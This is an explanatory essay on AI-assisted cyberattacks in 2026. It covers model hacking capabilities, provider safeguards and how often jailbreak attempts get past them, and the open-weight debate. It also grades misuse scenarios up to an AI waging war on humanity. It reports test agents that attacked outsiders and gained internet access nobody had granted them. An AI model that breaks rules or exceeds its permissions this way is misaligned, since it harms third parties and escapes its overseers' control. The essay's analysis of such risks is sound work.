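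This limit is weakening fast. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of hacking tasks that the best models complete with 80% success, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. The exact rate is uncertain because AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them.

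### Who can use the best models

AISI tested these models with their safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. Providers put several barriers between attackers and a model's full abilities.

Banning accounts is the simplest safeguard, but it works only after the provider has noticed misuse, and the attacker may return with a new or stolen account. Anthropic now also blocks individual requests. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models automatically stop prohibited work, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Riskier requests that could come from either an attacker or a defender go through a Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals keep working.

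OpenAI uses similar layers. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the first model the company had placed at that level. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. During one evaluation, it found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test. OpenAI delayed parts of the release while it strengthened the safeguards. It applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky, and it gave a small group of testers first access to the model's advanced hacking abilities.

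OpenAI also tested how often its models refuse when people try to trick them into giving forbidden hacking help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of these requests, and GPT-6 Astra 8.5%. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, about 59% of attackers would succeed at least once in ten tries. Real tries aren't independent, and each one gives the provider another reason to look at the account, so refusals protect best when someone is also monitoring accounts.

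Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities before long. In April it gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more would join.

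Some evidence suggests that such restrictions hold. The Russian-speaking criminal tried to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed. But restricting one model matters less once a rival releases something similar, and OpenAI announced the release of GPT-6 Astra about five months after Mythos Preview appeared. Astra's public version has safeguards that the tested version lacked, so access now depends more on those safeguards than on secrecy.

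The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls it "just not true" that Mythos Preview finds software flaws better than other models do. AISI's results give this some support, since GPT-5.5 came out in the same month and also finished The Last Ones, though half as often. But attacking a simulated network is a different task from finding software flaws, so the results don't settle whether he is right.

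### The dispute over open-weight models

None of these barriers works reliably on an open-weight model, which anyone can run privately. The main limit on these models has been their lower capability than closed models, but the gap is narrowing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models it tested in mid-2026 performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

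The best of these models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, stalled about a third of the way through The Last Ones. A full-length run with it cost $46, compared with roughly $85 with the comparable Claude models. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19 but got less far. The models' safeguards hardly hindered the testers.

If the gap stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026, and an equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would follow between January and April 2027. AISI warns against extrapolating from its results this way, because the closed models' jump in April was unusually large and open models may not match it with the same lag.

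The question became political in July 2026, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The US government considered restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter opposing them. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign.

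Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that powerful open models could lead to widespread and potentially devastating cyberattacks. In a statement published by Anthropic, he argues that these models may carry a higher risk because their makers can hardly monitor them and can't withdraw them after release. But he opposes banning American companies from using them, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He instead calls for mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

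The companies' letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open models to open-source software, which began as a challenge to secretive companies and now supports most of the internet. The letter also claims that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, but Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

People who think open models favour defenders often cite Hugging Face. Forlini reports that when the company discovered the attack on its systems in July, it first turned to a closed model, whose safeguards blocked the request. A victim's request for help with malicious code can look much like an attacker's. Hugging Face then used the open model GLM-5.2.

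The case is good evidence that safeguards can keep a victim from getting help in an emergency. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction for legitimate users than it ultimately wanted. But the case doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. Closed providers could fix part of the problem by verifying defenders before an emergency, and criminals can download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did.

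Amodei's main example of an advantage for attackers comes from biology, so it is also weak evidence about hacking. Producing and distributing a vaccine takes years, while programmers can often fix a software flaw in days. The comparison would fit better for organisations that take months to install the fix.

Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports critics' fear of "regulatory capture", in which safety rules could protect the largest AI companies from competitors. Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells the chips needed to run open models. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere. The best available is AISI's measurements, which suggest that defenders with access to the best closed models have a lead of some months. The harm from an open release depends largely on what those defenders repair in that time.

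### How easily defenders notice

In November, Google observed that attackers' automated tools give up stealth for speed. Otto calls the traces they leave noisy. An agent that tries dozens of approaches can leave a record of each failure, and a burst of strange requests is easier to spot than one login with a stolen password. This gives a well-staffed organisation a real chance to stop an agent before it gets far.

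However, the noise agents make helps defenders only if somebody is monitoring for it, and a small online shop may have nobody to read its security logs. Many of the organisations that agents can reach most easily are therefore the least likely to notice them.

The provider of a closed model may also notice an attacker, as Anthropic noticed GTG-1002, but an open-weight model offers no such second chance.

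We don't know how long agents will stay noisy, but attackers are interested in making them quieter. Guru and colleagues found that 84.4% of the banned accounts had used Claude for some form of "defence evasion", such as disguising code or interfering with security software. This was the largest category of activity in the study. However, much of this help was for hiding programs rather than making agents quieter, and the accounts that asked for it did not necessarily succeed.

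Evaluations so far provide little evidence about whether AI agents can avoid detection. AISI's earlier ranges did not penalise agents for setting off alarms, so the agents had no reason to avoid them. Irregular's 22 shorter challenges include evasion, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once, but these are separate exercises, not a long attack monitored by a security team. AISI is developing ranges with active defences, which would provide much better evidence.

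### From a break-in to money or lasting damage

Breaking into a system does not make money by itself. A thief has to use or sell stolen card numbers before the banks cancel them, and an extortionist has to persuade a victim to pay. JadePuffer's agent destroyed a database and kept no key to restore it, so it had nothing to sell back to the victim.

Attackers also seem to use AI less for these later stages. In Guru and colleagues' study, taking data out of a network and causing damage each made up 2.8% of the recorded activity. The data covers one provider's customers up to March 2026, before most of the large agent campaigns, so these shares may have grown. The clearest evidence that this limit is weakening comes from the thefts from online retailers and payment companies later that year, in which both attackers got hundreds of thousands of card records.

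Causing general collapse would be much harder than theft, because many essential services would have to fail together and stay down despite backups, repair teams and manual controls. Most criminals have no reason to attempt it, because they need victims who can pay and banks that can move the money. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The motives of today's attackers therefore remain a limit even as their abilities grow, but that limit would weaken if those abilities spread to people who want destruction for its own sake.

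Some states, however, do want the ability to damage an enemy's power or transport. The NCSC's head attributes three-quarters of cyberattacks on British infrastructure to hostile states, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* from RUSI, a London defence think tank. Fear of retaliation may restrain a government in peacetime, but that political limit could disappear quickly in a war.

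The technical obstacles to damaging infrastructure are also shrinking. Mythos Preview's three successes on Cooling Tower show that an AI system can carry an attack through to industrial controls, at least when nobody defends them. A real plant also has engineers on site and mechanical safety devices. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place. RUSI reports that the agency expects attackers to use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in outdated technology at scale. The agency's job includes persuading organisations to spend more on security, but its forecast is believable because AI agents have done best against systems that their owners neglected.

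### What defenders do with the same tools

Defenders can use a model that finds ways into a network to learn what they need to repair. In one AISI experiment, a model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user of a cloud system could reach other users' data. Finding it cost less than £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The low price matters because an attacker needs only one way in, so defenders have to check everything they own.

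Project Glasswing has tried this on a much larger scale. By late May, its partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company says the hard part is now verifying, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. As of June, software maintainers had fixed only 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, or about 6%, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

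Schneier also found it odd that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Withholding them is reasonable, since a public description of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but it prevents outsiders from checking how serious the flaws are or whether maintainers had sensible reasons to leave some for later. The June figure also comes only two months after the project began, which is not long for people who maintain open-source software in their spare time.

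Defenders have some advantages that attackers can't easily match. Google may have prevented a mass attack in May by finding an exploit that criminals had built with AI but not yet used. Software companies can also use a restricted model to find and fix some flaws in their code before releasing it.

When AI finds patches for software already in use, they help organisations that install them quickly but can put slower ones in more danger, because attackers with a system like exploit_agent can use each patch to work out the flaw it fixes.

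## How can plausible misuse be told from science fiction?

Bruce Schneier began writing about AI hackers in 2021. Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, recalls describing the idea back then as "mostly still science fiction, but not stupid science fiction". Some of it has since happened. Other scenarios that nobody has carried out may be months away, or may never happen, and how frightening they sound is a poor guide to which is which. Five questions work better:

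1. Has it already happened?
2. If not, has each step worked in a test?
3. Can the people likely to try it get the means?
4. Do they have a motive?
5. Which step is missing, and does it need more money, more engineering or science that nobody has yet?

One well-documented case shows that a scenario is plausible, provided the case covers the whole scenario and not just something similar. If there is no such case, it helps to write out each step, because a well-told story can hide an impossible one. Test results are somewhat weaker evidence when nobody was defending the system.

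The third question has become easier for attackers to satisfy. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) distinguishes the skill to carry out an attack from the ability to do so, which unskilled people used to get from tools written by others. Most AI systems, not only the best ones, can now carry out attacks with little prompting, although they do better when skilled people use them. The new attackers also tend to be outsiders who aren't bound by professional norms, so wider access to the means of attack may bring in people with different motives.

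A plausible motive requires that the attacker have no easier way to get the same thing. For example, a thief with a working password has little reason to pay for a sophisticated exploit.

The fifth question is the most useful for telling near-term misuse from distant misuse. Costs tend to fall without any effort by the attacker. With an engineering problem, people know roughly what to build but can't yet make it work reliably, and solving it may take months or years. If a step depends on unknown science, nobody can say whether it is possible at all.

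These answers place a scenario in one of three grades. It is documented if good evidence shows that it has happened in full at least once. It is partly shown if important steps have worked in real attacks or tests, and the missing steps look like problems of cost or engineering. It is speculative, though not necessarily impossible, if a necessary step depends on unknown science.

### Why a vivid story feels likelier than it is

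In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, which can't be right, because the suspension could also happen without an invasion. The invasion made the outcome easier to imagine, but it also added an event that had to happen.

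Fear has a similar effect. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021), Schneier observes that people exaggerate the risk of terrorism because it is horrifying, vivid, spectacular and random. A story about an AI system shutting down hospitals has all four qualities, which are absent from a story about a much more common kind of attack, such as one that exploits a reused password at a parts supplier.

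An attack can sound plausible because each step is likely to succeed, even when the attack as a whole is likely to fail. Suppose an attack needs five steps, each with a 70% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

Steps in a cyberattack are seldom independent, though, because several may depend on the same thing, such as the agent's skill. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be strong, with a 95% chance of succeeding at each step, or weak, with a 45% chance. The average chance at each step is still 70%. But a strong agent completes all five steps about 77% of the time and a weak one about 2%, for an average of about 40%.

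| How the steps are related | Calculation | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.7⁵ | 17% |
| All depend on whether the agent is strong or weak | Half of 0.95⁵ plus half of 0.45⁵ | 40% |
| Success at one guarantees success at the rest | 0.7 | 70% |

The true chance can also be lower than 17%, because success at one step may make the next one harder. An agent that gets in quickly by trying everything may set off alarms, and once an attacker has shut down one power station, the operators of the others will be on guard.

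The meaning of the 70% also matters. If it is a success rate, an attacker with a thousand targets can expect about 170 successes even at 17%, and the Cairn campaign did a lot of damage with a success rate of about 8%. But if it is somebody's confidence that a step is possible at all, the step may be impossible, and then all thousand attempts will fail.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a similar distinction in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and research could find out. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different because it mostly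 reflects how events might turn out, which more observation won't settle.

### Five scenarios and their grades

| Scenario | Grade | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One person breaches many companies | Documented | Nothing |
| Attackers abuse new flaws on a mass scale within days | Partly shown | Reliable exploits for difficult flaws |
| Malware spreads itself and carries its own model | Partly shown | A capable model that is small enough |
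| Attackers disable a country's essential services together | Partly shown | Success at many defended sites at once, with lasting effects |
| An AI pursues its own war on humanity | Speculative | A lasting hostile aim, and a way to win |

#### One person breaching many companies

This scenario counts as documented because, in the Cairn campaign, one hacker's AI agents apparently broke into the sites of more than 100 companies. The hacker still supplied the goal and the list of targets. There is much less evidence for the more frightening scenario in which a complete beginner does the same.

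#### Mass abuse of new flaws within days

Attackers managed this without AI when they exploited Log4Shell in 2021, but it is uncertain whether AI makes it routine or extends it to flaws that used to be too difficult to exploit. The PHP flaws of October 2026 had been that difficult. Researchers noticed them in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. The journalist Zack Whittaker explains in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (2026) that a team at the company Calif developed working exploits with help from AI earlier in 2026 and warned PHP's maintainers.

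Break-in attempts grew as fast as feared, but successful break-ins didn't keep pace. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and millions by the following day. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cybersecurity agency BSI, said his agency had expected "a much faster track of the attackers".

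On the day the fixes came out, Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said that nobody had succeeded yet but that someone soon would (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*). The first confirmed success came within a week, and Corvin soon reported targets in four countries.

Attackers succeeded within days, but not on a mass scale. The remaining step is an engineering problem that may soon be solved, since one security researcher told CNBC that his team had built a working exploit in less than a day. Of the three scenarios graded as partly shown, this is the closest to being documented.

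#### Self-spreading malware that carries its own model

Malware has never needed AI to spread by itself. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) describes how an investment bank, where Healey was on the security team, cut off its own internet access for a week when the Slammer worm struck in January 2003. Attackers have also used malware that gets commands from a language model, as LAMEHUG did in Ukraine. But LAMEHUG relied on an outside service, which defenders can spot and the provider can cut off. Malware that carried its own model would avoid that problem, so attackers have some motive to build it.

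Size is a large obstacle to a worm that carries its own language model. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, while even a fairly small language model takes up several gigabytes, roughly ten million times as much, and needs a lot of computing power to run. Small models are also the least capable, and even the best open-weight model that AISI tested in mid-2026 got only about a third of the way through a weakly defended practice network.

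These are problems of cost and engineering, and small models keep improving. The motive is mixed, however, because a worm's author quickly loses control of it, and most criminals want victims they can collect money from. No publicly known attack has combined the pieces, so this scenario only just qualifies for its grade.

#### Disabling a country's essential services

In December 2015, human hackers attacked Ukrainian power companies and left about 230,000 people without electricity for several hours. AI agents have reached simulated industrial controls in tests, though nobody was defending those systems. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical of most talk of AI catastrophe, accept in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that poorly defended hospitals, schools and power grids "will be at real risk".

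Disabling a whole country's services would take far more money and engineering, since many of them would have to fail together and stay down. Shared software would help the attackers, but everyone else would be on guard once the first services failed. Few groups other than states at war have a motive to attempt such an attack.

The PHP flaws interrupted services in a less dramatic way. Constantin reports that Japanese banks and airlines took their own services offline as a precaution. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other examples, including the Internet Archive, which was briefly offline while its staff repaired older versions of PHP with Claude's help. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, wrote afterwards that there "could have been no lights, no traffic signals". The emergency was real, but nothing made public about that week suggests that power or traffic systems came close to failing.

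#### An AI's own war on humanity

This scenario needs an AI system that forms a hostile aim nobody gave it, keeps that aim through training and testing, escapes control and then defeats everyone who tries to stop it. The nearest evidence comes from agents that attacked outsiders during tests, as in the Hugging Face break-in. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the person never wanted. These agents broke rules while pursuing a task people had set, which is a serious problem but isn't evidence that they wanted to harm humanity.

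Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They argue that people would trust a system with important decisions only after it had handled smaller ones well, and that a system that took instructions too literally would fail at the smaller ones. The Hugging Face case weakens this argument, because nobody had trusted OpenAI's agents with internet access and some of them got it anyway. But fighting a war is vastly different from cheating on a test, and the scenario is speculative because nobody knows whether an AI system could go from one to the other, or would ever try.

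The word "war" also covers only part of the danger. An AI system could do great harm without hostility, and harm of any kind must be at least as likely as harm through war.

### How the questions do on past predictions

In August 2018, a Reuters story in Insurance Journal opened by saying that "the nightmare scenario for computer security", AI programs that learn to evade the best defences, might "already have arrived". The story was about DeepLocker, an IBM demonstration program that stayed dormant until it recognised its target's face. The lead researcher expected to see such attacks in two or three years, so by 2021. But there is still no well-known attack with DeepLocker's design. Google first saw malware query a language model in a live operation in June 2025, and that malware worked quite differently.

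The first three questions would have made DeepLocker look plausible in 2018. The main step worked in a demonstration, and the building blocks were freely available. The question about motive would have raised a doubt, because capable attackers already had a simpler method. Stuxnet, the program American and Israeli intelligence agencies used against an Iranian uranium plant, had waited for its exact target without any AI. The story also suggested that nobody had caught AI-driven malware because it might be too good to catch. That could have been true, but a lack of evidence could never count against it.

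Schneier's 2021 forecast was much more accurate. He guessed that AI would routinely beat human teams in hacking contests in less than a decade, although an AI system called Mayhem had come last against such teams in 2016. He also thought that entirely autonomous attacks were still years away, and JadePuffer appeared five years later. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the AI company XBOW reached first place in the American rankings of HackerOne, a platform for reporting software flaws. Those rankings test a skill similar to the one tested in the 2016 contest.

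The forecast succeeded partly because it needed no unknown science. *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (Schneier, 2021) assumes no runaway superintelligence, androids or evil intent, and says that most of the hacks need no major research breakthrough. Schneier was still wrong about the type of AI involved. He thought that practical uses of general AI were probably decades away and concentrated on systems built for one task, but the agents now breaking into companies run on general-purpose language models. His boldest prediction, that AI would find large numbers of loopholes in tax law and financial rules, was still a prediction when he repeated it in November 2026.

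The PassGAN scare of 2023 shows a weakness in the five questions. News outlets warned that this AI tool could crack 51% of popular passwords in seconds. *AI will compromise your cybersecurity posture* (rysiek, 2026) points out that the website behind the claim had alarming charts but no explanation of what hardware the tool needed or how the passwords had been scrambled. The technology journalist Dan Goodin found that PassGAN did no better than conventional password-cracking programs.

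PassGAN's threat would be "documented" by the first question, because people had been cracking weak passwords for years. The questions establish whether an attack is plausible but not whether AI makes it worse, so readers should also compare it with what attackers could already do. They should also check what a percentage is a percentage of. In another example from rysiek, a claim that GPT-4 could exploit "87%" of a class of known flaws referred to 13 out of 15, which the researchers had picked by hand.

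Sceptics can be wrong too, so past false alarms are a good reason to check a new claim carefully, but not to assume that it is false. In the same post, from January 2026, rysiek dismissed the GTG-1002 campaign as ordinary automation that a small script could do. Six months later, JadePuffer's agent worked out why a login had failed and repaired the fault in 31 seconds, which a fixed script can't do unless its author foresaw that fault.

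Some current forecasts can soon be checked the same way. Mowshowitz reports that many people at a small conference in October 2026 expected the internet to become "a severely hostile place" within 6 to 12 months, or between April and October 2027. Some worried that people would have to assume attackers controlled any internet-connected phone, which is specific enough to be proved wrong. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, write that AI's boosters and fiercest critics agree that cyber disruptions "will become a way of life". It's hard to say what evidence would count against that forecast, though it may well be right.

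### How much proof should people wait for?

Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet, which people will adapt to over decades. They accept that criminals can misuse it sooner, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a company to reorganise its work. But they would put the main defences at the target, such as email filters and patched software, rather than in the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't give the model enough information to distinguish marketing from fraud.

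GTG-1002's attack supports this argument because the group divided it into jobs that each looked like ordinary technical work. However, AI providers can watch accounts, which an email filter can't do, and that is how Anthropic caught the group.

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson challenged their view of the risks in Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. As Narayanan and Kapoor describe it, Thompson accepted their argument about jobs but thought that dangers such as cyberattacks could justify extraordinary regulation, including limits on what companies may release. They replied that an intervention is more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, the more of these things it does:

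- It restricts people because of harm that somebody expects, before the harm has occurred.
- It burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of making laws.

They also doubt that restrictions would achieve much, since open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They would rather use those months to help hospitals, schools and small government agencies find and fix their weaknesses. One precedent they cite is encryption, whose export the American government restricted for fear that criminals would use it. The government later withdrew the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

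In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues put more weight on the danger of waiting. AI systems improve quickly while evidence about a new risk accumulates slowly, so a government that waits for firm proof may act too late, although one that acts early may choose measures that don't work. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies more directly to Narayanan and Kapoor. It disputes that anyone can separate out "speculative" risks and give them low priority, or prepare only for immediate ones.

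The events of 2026 support Bengio and colleagues on timing. Sysdig reported JadePuffer, probably the first autonomous attack, on 1 July. By mid-October, the Cairn campaign had broken into about 100 companies. A government that waited for the first documented case would have had less than four months to prepare for a mass campaign, and few legislatures act that quickly. But many of the year's victims could have protected themselves with prompt patching and a second login check, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor on how to use that time.

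It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether a precaution was worthwhile. Before the PHP flaws became public, researchers and maintainers spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts. The feared mass break-ins didn't happen, and in December Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the flaws had been a real emergency or the response an overreaction. Whittaker, who had expected a wave of attacks, credits both the preparation and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws.

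The difficulty probably mattered more in the first days, when tens of millions of internet services were still running affected versions. Early fixes can't have protected those services, though filters run by companies like Cloudflare may have shielded some. But the preparation took little effort compared with the damage a wave of break-ins would have done, and nobody could have known beforehand how long the difficulty would delay attackers.

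A measure should therefore require more proof the more harm it would do if the fear behind it turned out to be wrong. Patching, backups and monitoring already help against documented attackers, so they are justified without settling the argument about speculative ones. A ban on open-weight models would burden many people who have done nothing wrong and would be hard to enforce, so its supporters should have to show that it would delay misuse long enough to matter. For an AI's war on humanity, early funding is best spent on researching whether the missing steps are possible. That uncertainty is, by Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition, the kind that research can reduce.
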